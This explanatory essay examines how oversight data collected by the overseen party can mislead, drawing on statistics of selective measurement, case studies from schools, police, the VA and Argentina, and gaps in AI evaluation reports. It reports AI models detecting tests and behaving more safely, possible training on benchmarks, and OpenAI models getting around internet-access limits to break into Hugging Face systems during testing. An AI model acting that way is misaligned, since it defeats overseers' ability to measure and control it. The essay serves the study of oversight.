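# Oversight data whose collection is controlled by the party being overseen

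## Who decides what is measured

Oversight means checking an organisation's conduct on behalf of people outside it, as an environment agency does with factories, a drug regulator with manufacturers and a parliament with ministries. Overseers observe little of this conduct directly. The agency reads emission figures and the regulator reads trial results, and often the organisation being overseen collected the data itself or decided where and when others could collect it. Governments, outside testers and the public rely on artificial intelligence (AI) companies in the same way, since much of what they know about the risks of a new AI system comes from tests that its maker chose.

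The overseen party is the company, agency or local government whose conduct the data should check. The overseer is whoever relies on the data to judge that conduct, such as a regulator, an outside evaluator, a parliament or the public. Coverage is the share of the relevant places, times, systems and cases that someone measures. A city that reads all its official air monitors every hour still has low coverage if those monitors measure very little of the air its residents breathe. A coverage decision is a choice about what, where and when to measure, including a choice to leave a gap.

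### Five choices

Take a company that runs several factories and has to report its air pollution. It may hold as many as five choices.

The company may decide which pollutants to measure, and a substance left off the list has no readings. It may also decide at which factories to measure, on which side of the fence, and at what times. Readings from a calm night shift can differ a good deal from those taken on a busy morning. The company may decide when to leave gaps too, since instruments need maintenance and an operator can schedule it for the dirtiest days. Once the readings exist, the company may decide which results to pass on. This is not a coverage decision, because it comes after the measuring, but it can have much the same effect on the overseer. Someone who receives no figure for March usually cannot tell whether the company took no reading that month or took one and withheld it.

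Different parties may control different choices about measurement. A law may list the pollutants to measure and let the company choose where to measure them, or it may set both but not cover breakdowns. A company that controls a choice does not necessarily abuse it. Nobody can measure everything, so somebody has to choose, and the overseen party often knows best where trouble is likely. A conscientious company might measure its worst factories first, which would make it look dirtier than it is. But the overseer cannot tell from the readings alone whether the company chose conscientiously or abused its control.

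### Ten sites, four readings

Suppose a company runs ten sites, and the legal limit at each is 40 units of some pollutant. Seven sites emit 30 units each, and the other three break the law by emitting 80 each. The average across all ten is 45. The budget covers four measurements, and the company, which knows its own sites, chooses where to take them.

The company chooses which four readings the overseer receives, and it picks clean ones. Each is 30 units, so the overseer sees an average of 30 and no violations. The instruments worked and the staff copied the numbers correctly, but the readings give the false impression that the company is comfortably within the limit.

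Now let the overseer draw the four sites by lot. There are 210 ways to choose four sites out of ten, and 35 of them avoid all three bad sites, so the chance of missing every bad site is 35 in 210, or 1 in 6. The full range of outcomes looks like this:

| Bad sites among the four drawn | Ways to draw them | Chance | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 1 in 6 | 30 |
| One | 105 | 1 in 2 | 42.5 |
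| Two | 63 | 3 in 10 | 55 |
| Three | 7 | 1 in 30 | 67.5 |

A random draw does not guarantee an accurate result. None of the four possible averages equals the true figure of 45, and there is a one-in-six chance that the overseer draws the same violation-free sample the company would have supplied. Otherwise, the sample includes at least one violation. Over many draws the errors cancel and the results average 45, whereas the company's selection always gives 30.

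The two procedures also differ in how strongly four clean readings suggest that all ten sites are clean. If the overseer drew the four sites at random, four clean readings are certain when all ten sites are clean and have a 1 in 6 chance when three are bad, so they favour the first explanation by six to one. If the company chose the sites, four clean readings are certain in both cases, so they show that those four sites are clean but don't help decide between the two explanations.

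More data does not quickly correct the bias that arises when a company chooses which of its sites to measure. If three of its ten sites are bad, the company can measure seven and still report only clean ones, whereas seven sites chosen at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of missing all the bad ones. Only an eighth measurement would force the company to include a bad site.

The example assumes that the company knows which sites are bad. If it had no idea, its selection would hide them no better than a random one. But it does not need to be certain, because fuel bills, complaints from neighbours or last year's readings would be enough to bias the selection.

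### Three neighbouring problems

Control over coverage is different from falsification, though the two are easy to confuse. If a company writes down 30 when the instrument showed 80, it has falsified a reading, and someone else can expose this by repeating the measurement, which is called a back-check. But a back-check at the four sites in the example would confirm all four numbers. Penalties for false statements would not apply either, because the company made none.

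Controlling what is measured also differs from improving the measured number at the expense of the real goal, which economists and AI researchers know as Goodhart's law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that once a metric becomes a target for compliance, people optimise the metric and lose sight of the outcome it stood for. A company that fits filters only at the four monitored sites is doing this. It has changed its conduct in response to the measurement, whereas in the ten-site example nothing changed at any site. The two problems reinforce each other, since an overseen party that knows exactly where measurements will be taken can limit its improvements to those places. The practice also occurs in AI. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that if every model scores 95% on a standard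 test, the companies may be training their models on that test.

A developer's control over what is measured can also be confused with a problem peculiar to AI. Some AI models can tell a test from real use and behave differently, for instance more safely, when they detect one. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for deception, calls this evaluation awareness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that it has become more common in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries. The model's own behaviour distorts the results, and the developer may be as misled as everyone else. A developer could test its model in every relevant setting, publish all the results and still be wrong about how the model behaves in real use. Conversely, a model that never detects a test will look safe if its developer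 tests it only on the tasks it handles well.

### The terms of AI testing

An AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or actions. Most models learned to do so from large amounts of data. Bengio and colleagues define an AI developer as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts such models. A deployer puts a model to use, whether or not it built the model, as a bank does when it answers customers with a chatbot bought from a developer. Many developers are also deployers. Either can be an overseen party, and the deployer's part is easy to forget, although most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and news organisations.

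An evaluation is a systematic test of a model. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. A safety evaluation measures how the model tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to misuse it. The results of both depend heavily on the tester's effort. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so a short or half-hearted test tends to make the model look safer than it is. Deciding what to measure therefore includes deciding how much effort to put into the test.

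Developers publish their results in a model report, often called a "system card" or "model card", which describes a new model and the tests it went through. Regulators and customers rely on these reports because rerunning the tests takes money, computing power and access.

Which version of the model gets tested is also an open question. During training, a developer saves snapshots of the model's internal numbers, called checkpoints. An evaluation of one checkpoint may not hold for a later one, or for the product after its next update, so the choice of checkpoint can affect the results.

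Many models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can reveal risks that the final answer doesn't show. Outside testers usually work without it, through an API (application programming interface), which lets them send questions and receive answers but not see the model's inner workings.

Developers also use new models in their own research and operations before release, and Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the case to show that outside testing before release has covered little of what happens inside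 developers. An overseer who measures only at release misses an earlier period in which harm can already occur.

### Who chooses the evaluations of a new model

The developer mostly decides what is measured. The leading companies say in their published safety policies that outsiders will take part in testing, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind qualify this with "as appropriate" and OpenAI with "when available and feasible", as Charnock and colleagues document. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, says developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield meaningful results. That is a sensible aim, but the developer still judges what is likely to be meaningful.

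Developers' control over what is measured shows in the reports they publish about their own models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers issued at release on seven topics, from bias to energy use. Only about 8% had anything on the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Reporting on environmental impacts fell after the third quarter of 2023. Inability is an unlikely explanation, since developers had reported on these impacts before. One of the ten developer representatives interviewed for the study said that companies keep quiet about environmental impacts to avoid looking bad. Other gaps exist because there are hardly any reliable methods for measuring privacy and labour conditions. Because the study scored what developers reported, it cannot distinguish tests they never ran from tests they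 ran but did not publish.

The timing of evaluations is loosely defined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety policies, gave one developer zero for evaluation frequency because its policy set no interval and said only that the developer typically repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training. Outside testers have rarely received a model more than a few weeks before launch, and some told Axios in July 2026 that their time had shrunk to days. They often share one connection with a cap on the number of questions, so the developer's settings limit how much of the model they can examine.

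Confidential contracts between developers and evaluators usually set the terms for which results are published. Brundage and colleagues conclude that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Readers of the published reports can seldom judge how far that influence went. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside organisations and found that only three disclosed anything about how the evaluators were chosen or paid.

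Anyone can test a product once it is on sale, and Reuel and colleagues found these later studies far more detailed than the developers' own, with an average score of 2.64 against 0.77 out of a maximum of 3. But a tester who sees only the product cannot work out how much electricity its training consumed or how the developer uses it in-house. The British and American government institutes for AI testing have examined models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. OpenAI invites outsiders to run their own evaluations of selected risks, review its methods and try the model on specialist tasks. The British institute, AISI, says one of the main benefits of independent testing is that testers can choose which risks to evaluate without conflicts of interest. That freedom is limited as long as developers can refuse access. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a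 nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side".

The European Union's code of practice for AI models now requires companies that sign it to have independent evaluators test their models, an Illinois law requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators inside their companies. In all three arrangements, the developer still engages the evaluator.

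## What incomplete coverage does to an estimate

A developer that engages its own evaluator can still influence which parts of its conduct go unmeasured. The overseer then has to estimate the whole from the measured part. How wrong the estimate can be depends on how much is missing and why.

### Missing at random or not

Suppose a factory's air monitor has no readings for a tenth of the year. If lightning knocked it out on scattered days, those days were probably much like the rest, and the average of the remaining readings is a fair estimate. But if the operator switched the monitor off whenever the furnace smoked, the average is too low. Someone who sees only the remaining readings may not be able to tell which happened.

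Statisticians call data missing at random when the chance that a value goes unrecorded does not depend on the value itself, and missing not at random when it does. The usual definition allows that chance to vary with known differences between cases. Gaps may be more common at weekends, for example, as long as dirty weekend days are no more likely to go missing than clean ones. An analyst can then average weekends and weekdays separately and weight each average by its share of all days.

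Researchers disagree about how often the assumption holds. Donald Rubin, the statistician who popularised the term in 1976, argued that it becomes more credible as investigators record more background facts about each case. The economist Charles Manski sees no general reason why it should. Dominitz and Manski (2025) restate his case in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, using wages as an example. Economists observe a wage only if the person took the job, and people turn down jobs that pay too little, so the missing wages tend to be low. Recording everyone's age and education does not necessarily correct for this.

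Oversight resembles the wage case because an overseen party can often guess a reading before deciding whether to take it. Analysts usually cannot tell from the observed data whether the assumption applies, as Roderick Little, a frequent collaborator of Rubin's, concedes in a passage quoted by Dominitz and Manski.

### The size of the error

Let c be the coverage, M the average of the measured cases and U the average of the unmeasured ones. The true average is cM + (1 − c)U. Subtracting this from M gives the error of the observed average:

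error = (1 − c) × (M − U)

In the ten-site example, the company measured four clean sites, so c is 0.4 and M is 30. The other six sites, three clean and three bad, average 55. The error is 0.6 × (30 − 55) = −15, which is the 30 the overseer saw minus the true average of 45.

The number of measurements does not appear in the formula. A company with 10,000 sites that measured 4,000 clean ones would produce the same error if the rest averaged 55. The error shrinks only if coverage rises or the measured cases become more like the unmeasured ones, which random selection achieves on average. The overseer knows M but not U, and may not know c either. Calculating coverage requires a count of all cases, including the unmeasured ones, and the overseen party often supplies that count too.

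### Worst-case bounds

Manski handles the unknown U by considering every value it could take. Suppose a company runs a million sessions of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The company logs 90% of the sessions, and reviewers find misconduct in 900 of those 900,000, or 0.1%.

If none of the 100,000 unlogged sessions involved misconduct, the total is 900 sessions in a million, or 0.09%. If all of them did, the total is 100,900, or 10.09%. The true rate is somewhere in that range, and the logs alone can't show where. The range is ten percentage points wide because 10% of sessions went unlogged, and it would be just as wide if 90% of a billion sessions were logged.

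Worst-case bounds are especially wide relative to the logged rate when the conduct in question is rare. If 99.9% of sessions were logged and the conduct appeared in 0.1% of those, the upper bound would be about 0.2%, twice the logged rate. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran considered such bounds for surveys in 1953 but dropped the idea because the results were often very conservative, and Manski took it up again decades later. Dominitz and Manski apply the bounds to an American election poll from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump. Fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded, so his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

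The method also requires the quantity being estimated to have a natural minimum and maximum. A rate of misconduct cannot exceed 100%, but a factory's emissions are limited only by what the plant can physically produce.

### Who vouches for the assumptions

To get a narrower range, an analyst has to assume something about the unlogged sessions.

| Assumption about the unlogged sessions | Range for the true rate | Who could vouch for it |
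|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09% to 10.09% | Nobody needs to |
| At least as much misconduct as in the logged ones | 0.10% to 10.09% | Anyone who knows the company had a motive to hide misconduct could argue for it |
| At most ten times the logged rate | 0.09% to 0.19% | Someone who has recorded a sample of sessions of the kind that normally go unlogged |
| The same rate as in the logged ones | 0.10% | Someone who knows why each gap arose |

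Being suspicious of the company barely changes the range. Lowering the upper bound requires assuming that the unlogged sessions are not much worse than the logged ones, and that assumption favours the company. Often only the company knows why the logs are missing. If a server failed at unpredictable times, which maintenance records might confirm, that would support assuming equal rates in logged and unlogged sessions. Equal rates would be much harder to believe if customers or engineers could switch logging off.

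Economists call the limit of ten times the logged rate a bounded-variation assumption. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters could find a credible limit by following up with people who did not respond and comparing the polls with election results. An overseer of AI agents would need similar evidence, such as an outsider's recordings of some sessions the company would not have logged.

Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) therefore recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range. A company that publishes only the 0.1% has made the strongest assumption in the table, even if it doesn't state that assumption.

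### Why a huge dataset can be worse than a small one

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng wrote the same error in another form. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that it is always the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population on record, the same quantity as c. The standard deviation σ measures how much the values vary across the population. The correlation ρ is calculated across the whole population, between each case's value and whether it was recorded, coded as 1 if it was and 0 if it was not.

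The observed average minus the true average equals the covariance of the values with the ones and zeros, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives the formula. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any selection, random or not, provided the recorded values are correct. In the ten-site example, ρ is about −0.53, √((1 − f)/f) is about 1.22 and σ is about 22.9, so their product is about −15.

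Under random sampling, ρ, the correlation between whether a case is included and the value being measured, is typically about one divided by the square root of the population size, so it shrinks toward zero as the population grows. Other ways of selecting cases seldom have this property. If ρ stays fixed while the population grows, the error grows relative to that of a random sample of the same size. Meng estimated from a large survey that ρ was about −0.005 for support for Trump in 2016, a correlation most researchers would ignore. With a ρ of that size, an estimate from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, is about as accurate as one from 400 people drawn at random. The usual formula would give the estimate from 2.3 million people a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but a realistic margin is about 5 points.

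*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports that the pattern returned in 2024. The poll's errors for Trump exceeded ten standard deviations in the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas, but stayed within the normal range in small states such as Vermont.

The same arithmetic applies to the million agent sessions. If 1% of the unlogged sessions involved misconduct, ten times the rate in the logged sessions, the true rate would be 0.19%. The 900,000 logged sessions would then estimate that rate about as accurately as a random sample of 2,300 would.

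Size still matters. Meng compared a dataset covering 80% of a population with a random survey of 1% of the population that had a 60% response rate. The larger dataset is more accurate unless its ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. But nobody can calculate ρ from the recorded data alone, because those data contain no unrecorded cases for comparison. Calculating it requires the true average from another source.

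### The vaccine surveys

During the American vaccination campaign of 2021, survey estimates of uptake could be checked against the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count of doses reported by states. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. In May, a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high, and an Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 responses was 4.2 points too high. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

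The Facebook survey reached only active Facebook users, and the Census Bureau could contact only the 81% or so of households for which it had an email address or mobile number, though no one was trying to hide unvaccinated people. Ipsos, by contrast, recruited by post and gave internet access to people who had none. Statistical adjustment did not make up for these differences. The Census Bureau weighted its answers for race and education, but its estimate was still off by more than ten percentage points in late May. Smaller surveys can also be wrong. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them missed the official figure.

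The designers of the Facebook survey, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), objected in *Big data, big problems* that they had built it to spot changes and compare places, and that a steady bias largely cancels out of such comparisons. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did in late March. They also noted that a ρ calculated from the total error includes false answers as well as selection. But Bradley and colleagues found that the two large surveys also overestimated how fast vaccinations were rising, so the bias was not steady throughout.

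Reinhart and Tibshirani's argument is good for a survey whose operator has no stake in the answers, but weaker for oversight. A trend is reliable only if the rule for what gets recorded stays roughly the same, and an overseen party that controls the rule can change it when results get worse. The party can also be far more selective about what it records than a survey is by accident. The ρ of −0.53 in the ten-site example is about a hundred times the ρ Meng found for Trump voters, and is the most negative value possible with that example's numbers.

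### Correcting for chosen sites

Specialists in spatial statistics have tried to model how measurement sites are chosen. They typically map a quantity from measurements at scattered points, such as drill holes that a mining company placed where it expected rich ore. Diggle, Menezes and Su (2009), in *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, call sampling preferential when the choice of locations depends statistically on the quantity measured there. Placing air monitors in cities is not preferential if the analysis accounts for population and nothing else links the sites to the pollution.

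Their model treats pollution as a smooth random surface S, which is positive where the air is dirtier than average and negative where it is cleaner. The density of monitoring sites at a point x is exp(α + βS(x)), where α sets how many sites there are overall and β sets how strongly siting follows pollution. If β is 0, siting is unrelated to pollution. If β is 2, each extra unit of pollution multiplies the density of sites by about 7.4. If β is negative, sites are sparser where pollution is high, as one would expect from an operator avoiding bad readings.

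An analyst who fits the model estimates β and the surface together, so the positions of the sites become evidence alongside the readings. If β is negative, an area without monitors is probably dirtier than nearby readings suggest, and the estimate there goes up.

Diggle and colleagues simulated a region with 100 sampling sites and an average level of 4. When sites were concentrated where levels were high (β = 2), the standard method, which ignores how sites were chosen, overpredicted the level at a test point by about 1. When sites were chosen at random, its bias was close to zero. In 1997 environmental monitoring data from Galicia in northern Spain, they estimated β at about −2.2, which means sites were concentrated where levels were low. Allowing for this materially changed the results.

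The correction depends on an accurate description of how the sites were chosen. The formula assumes that the density of sites changes smoothly with pollution. If a company instead avoids only the places where it expects to break the legal limit, the fitted model could be badly wrong. *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. Under a broader version of the model, ordinary regression still correctly estimates how pollution varies with recorded factors such as traffic or altitude, even if the analyst ignores how the sites were chosen. Only the overall level is wrong, but an overseer usually needs that level because a legal limit applies to it. The paper's method can correct the level too without specifying the exact link between siting and pollution, though it still assumes that both follow random surfaces of a particular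 mathematical type.

Records of past siting decisions can help reduce the bias. *Reducing estimation bias in adaptively changing monitoring networks with preferential site selection* (2014) used changes in the British network for black smoke, a form of soot, between 1970 and 1996 to learn how its designers selected sites. In simulations, this greatly reduced the bias. Adjusting for obvious explanations of where monitors were placed may not be enough, however, because *A fast Monte Carlo test for preferential sampling* (2020) still found preferential siting in the British network after allowing for population density.

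### What analysis cannot repair

Analysts often correct a sample by weighting. If a site had a one-in-four chance of being measured, its reading counts four times, to represent four sites. This requires knowing the chances, and Meng notes that they are almost never known for data that nobody sampled by design. Weighting also fails for anything that had no chance of being measured. If a company never logs a certain kind of session, there are no records of it to weight.

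More data of the same kind does not help either. Dominitz and Manski argue that only information about the missing cases helps, and that it has to come from assumptions or a different type of data, such as official income records for people who refuse to state their income in a survey. The CDC's count provided such data for the vaccine surveys, but few overseers have an equivalent.

Some gaps in coverage can be filled later. A regulator can send an inspector to a factory that has not been measured. But nobody can measure the air on a past day when the monitor was off, and US air-quality rules allow a number of such days. Similarly, an AI company that kept no record of a session may have nothing to hand over, even if the overseer has the power to demand it.

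## Choosing what counts

An overseer can hold every record and still get a misleading total if the overseen party decides which records to count. The definition behind a figure determines which cases it includes and which results count as good. Whether the overseen party writes that definition or applies someone else's to its own cases, it can make the figure look better without improving its conduct.

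### Pupils left out of the average

Suppose 68 of a school's 100 pupils would pass a test, and the school needs a pass rate of 70%. If it exempts three pupils who would fail, 68 of the remaining 97 pass, which raises the rate to 70.1% without any pupil learning more.

In the 1990s Texas rated its schools partly on pass rates that excluded pupils in special education, and schools had a large say in which pupils those were. *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (Cullen and Reback 2006) found a moderate tendency for schools to exempt more pupils when doing so could lift their rating. In Florida, schools became more likely to reclassify poor and low-scoring pupils as disabled once the state introduced high-stakes tests (Figlio and Getzler 2002, *Accountability, Ability and Disability*). The change was concentrated in low-income schools close to failing the state's rating, which is hard to explain by need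 alone, though some of those pupils may have needed the support.

Suspensions can have the same effect, since a suspended pupil may miss the test. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, Figlio (2006) compared pairs of Florida pupils suspended for the same incident. The weaker pupil tended to get the longer suspension all year, but the gap widened around test dates.

These economists could detect the missing pupils because the school records they used also covered pupils who didn't take the tests. The federal No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, then took much of the choice away from schools by requiring them to test at least 95% of pupils overall and in each main group, including pupils with disabilities. A school could still keep three pupils in 100 away and comply. The act also let each state decide what score counted as "proficient".

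### Crimes the police did not record

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, sets the rules for what the police count as a crime. Since 2002, a national standard has required officers to go by the victim's evidence rather than their own opinion of it. But the 43 local forces applied the rules to the reports they received, and for years the government gave them targets for reducing the resulting figures.

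In the Public Administration Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013), serving and former officers told members of parliament how police misrecorded crime. Rodger Patrick, a former chief inspector, described "cuffing", or making crimes disappear from the records, a term taken from the conjuror's trick of hiding things up a sleeve. An officer might disbelieve the victim, log a theft as lost property, or count break-ins to five or six cars in one street as a single crime. James Patrick (no relation), a constable in London's Metropolitan Police, said his force moved robberies into "theft-snatch", a category the Home Office did not recognise. He also said that some officers classed a case as a "crime-related incident" until they had solved it, which kept unsolved cases out of the crime figures. He estimated from his own analysis that rape and other serious sexual offences in London were under-recorded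 by 22% to 25%.

Sir Andrew Dilnot, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, told the Public Administration Select Committee that a monitoring report had already raised concerns about the lack of regular audits since 2007–08. The police figures had also been diverging from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which doesn't depend on police recording because it asks people about crimes they have experienced. In January 2014 the authority withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from the police figures, as Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014) recounts.

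The police inspectorate then audited all 43 forces. According to HMIC's *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014), the forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences, close to the constable's estimate for London. Forces had also wrongly cancelled 664 of the 3,246 crime records the inspectors checked, including more than 200 rapes. But 96% of the recorded crimes were in the right category, so downgrading of the "theft-snatch" kind was a smaller problem nationally than failing to record crimes at all.

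HMIC found little hard evidence of dishonesty. It mainly blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules, although several forces accepted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past. An overseer who relies on the total is misled equally by dishonest recording and by honest mistakes. HMIC also acknowledged that it had once strongly promoted the target culture itself.

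Regular audits resumed after 2014. Inspectors now draw random samples of incident records and listen to the original phone calls, so they can check decisions not to record a crime. *How effectively do the police record crime?*, by the same inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, estimates that forces recorded 94.8% of reported crime in 2023–25, up from 80.5% in 2014. About 285,000 crimes a year still go unrecorded. The two percentages are not exactly comparable, because since May 2023 the Home Office has required only one record for some combinations of offences that previously needed two. But HMICFRS attributes the increase largely to better recording.

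All nine forces interviewed for the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) said inspections had been instrumental in improving their recording, but such gains can be lost. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of crime in 2016 but only 85.6% in the 2021–22 inspections, according to the review's findings chapter, *What we found*. Inspection has also led to some over-recording, because some forces record doubtful cases for fear that an inspector will mark them down. HMICFRS found that 2.3% of recorded crimes should not have been in the figures.

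Better recording can make crime appear to rise. The police recorded 3.6 million crimes in the year to March 2015 and 5.2 million in the year to March 2026. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) attributes the rise largely to improved recording. But the audited improvement alone would account for an increase of only about 18%, so other changes in rules, reporting and police activity probably also contributed. The Crime Survey's headline measure, which also includes fraud, has fallen by 14% since 2017. As of July 2026, the police figures are still not accredited official statistics, and ONS considers them a better guide to police activity than to crime trends, with exceptions such as homicide.

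### The Phoenix waiting list

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, and in the early 2010s it aimed to see patients within 14 days. Waiting times counted towards awards and pay rises. The department measured the wait from a "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen. This definition is sensible, since a patient who calls in March about a check-up in June has not waited three months, but the hospital's own schedulers entered the date.

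At the Phoenix VA hospital system, some schedulers entered the date of the appointment as the desired date, so the recorded wait was zero days. Of 79 employees interviewed for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), 30 said they had used the wrong date. Eleven had "fixed", or been told to "fix", waits of more than 14 days by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date.

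A wrong date is a false entry, so a back-check can expose it. The inspector general's staff sampled 226 first appointments and looked for the earliest sign that each patient had wanted care. According to their interim report, quoted in Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix VA Investigation*, the average wait was 115 days, whereas the hospital had reported 24. About 84% of the patients had waited more than 14 days, compared with the 43% the hospital had reported.

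The sample could not show how long patients had waited if they never got an appointment, and many of them were also missing from the official list. A new patient's recorded wait began only when staff booked an appointment or added the patient to the electronic waiting list. Until then, the request might exist only as a printout, which some employees kept in their desks for days or weeks. The VA Office of Inspector General found about 1,400 veterans on the list and more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it, so the list covered at most 29% of the people it found waiting to be scheduled. Staff had routinely destroyed the printouts after processing them, to protect personal information, so nobody could determine how many patients' requests had been held in desks.

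Disorganisation may also have made waits look shorter. In February 2014 the hospital's head of primary care suspected that clerks were so far behind that they booked appointments only in the next month or so. He had asked whether they had orders to avoid later dates, and was told they did not. But senior managers knew about the unofficial lists, and regional reports in 2012 and 2013 had already found that the hospital was breaking the scheduling rules. National headquarters waived the 2013 requirement for hospital directors to certify that they followed those rules.

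The full extent emerged after Samuel Foote, a retired Phoenix doctor, and other staff spoke out. The inspector general identified 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not establish that the delays caused any deaths. Investigations at 93 VA sites confirmed that manipulation was widespread. The department removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts and turned on an audit trail in its scheduling software that showed who had changed a record. Staff in Phoenix contacted more than 5,000 veterans to speed up their care, according to the department's statement *VA Acting Secretary*.

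### Argentina's inflation index

In January 2007 Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of consumer prices at INDEC, the national statistics institute. High inflation embarrassed the government and cost it money, because payments on part of its debt rose with the official index. From then on, government appointees oversaw which goods and prices entered the index and how the institute combined them. Reported inflation fell well below most private economists' estimates. The government fined some of those who published their own figures.

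The economist Alberto Cavallo, working from abroad, collected prices without relying on the institute. His software read the prices on a large supermarket's website every day from October 2007 to March 2011. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he reported that inflation measured this way was roughly 20% a year, nearly three times the official rate of 8%.

The gap between the online index and official inflation in Argentina could have arisen because the index used one supermarket's prices rather than the whole economy's. To check this, Cavallo applied the same method to supermarkets in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. The online index came close to official inflation in those countries, so the method was unlikely to have caused the gap in Argentina.

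The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in 2013. After the government changed in December 2015, INDEC stopped publishing the discredited index. It introduced a new one in 2016, and the Fund lifted its censure later that year. Cavallo's figures had shown that the official inflation rate was far too low, but not which of the institute's decisions were responsible.

### What AI model reports leave out

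AI developers have wider control over definitions than an English police force or a Texas school, because they usually choose the test, the score that would cause concern and the meaning of a pass. In 2025, a group of researchers tried to make such choices visible with STREAM, a checklist for reporting results on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Three of those researchers, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, applied it to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

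The three reports appeared in spring 2025, before the checklist existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. For 16 of the 23 items, at least one report gave some of the information on at least one test. The other seven items appeared in none of the reports. No single report came close to covering all 16. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 applicable items on any one test, and the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 on a test of laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risks. The table shows some of the differences and shared gaps.

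| Item on the checklist | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores on a virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled margins of error on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| An example question from a test | No | No | No |
| Full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities | No | No | No |
| Results that would have led to a different conclusion | No | No | No |

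These omissions can change how a reader understands the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not how much the model could do. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison on the virology test somewhat favors the model, because the humans had taken a harder version.

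The choice of test version also affects whether a report shows progress. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test that required picking one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. The test's maker, SecureBio, later gave both models a harder version that required picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI's use of the easier one is no sign of bad faith. Still, readers of the report had little way of knowing that the test might have been too easy to show a difference. For the laboratory protocols test, by contrast, OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed the format.

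Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge but gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether it tested memory for facts or the ability to plan. Developers may fear that published questions will help attackers, or will end up in training data and spoil the test. Reed and colleagues respond that publishing a single question with the dangerous details removed would carry little risk.

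The last row of the table covers what counts as passing. Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally. But none of the reports stated concretely which results, taken together, would have made the company conclude that its model was more dangerous. Without this, a company can decide what a score means after seeing it. Readers also have to trust that the company reported all its test runs.

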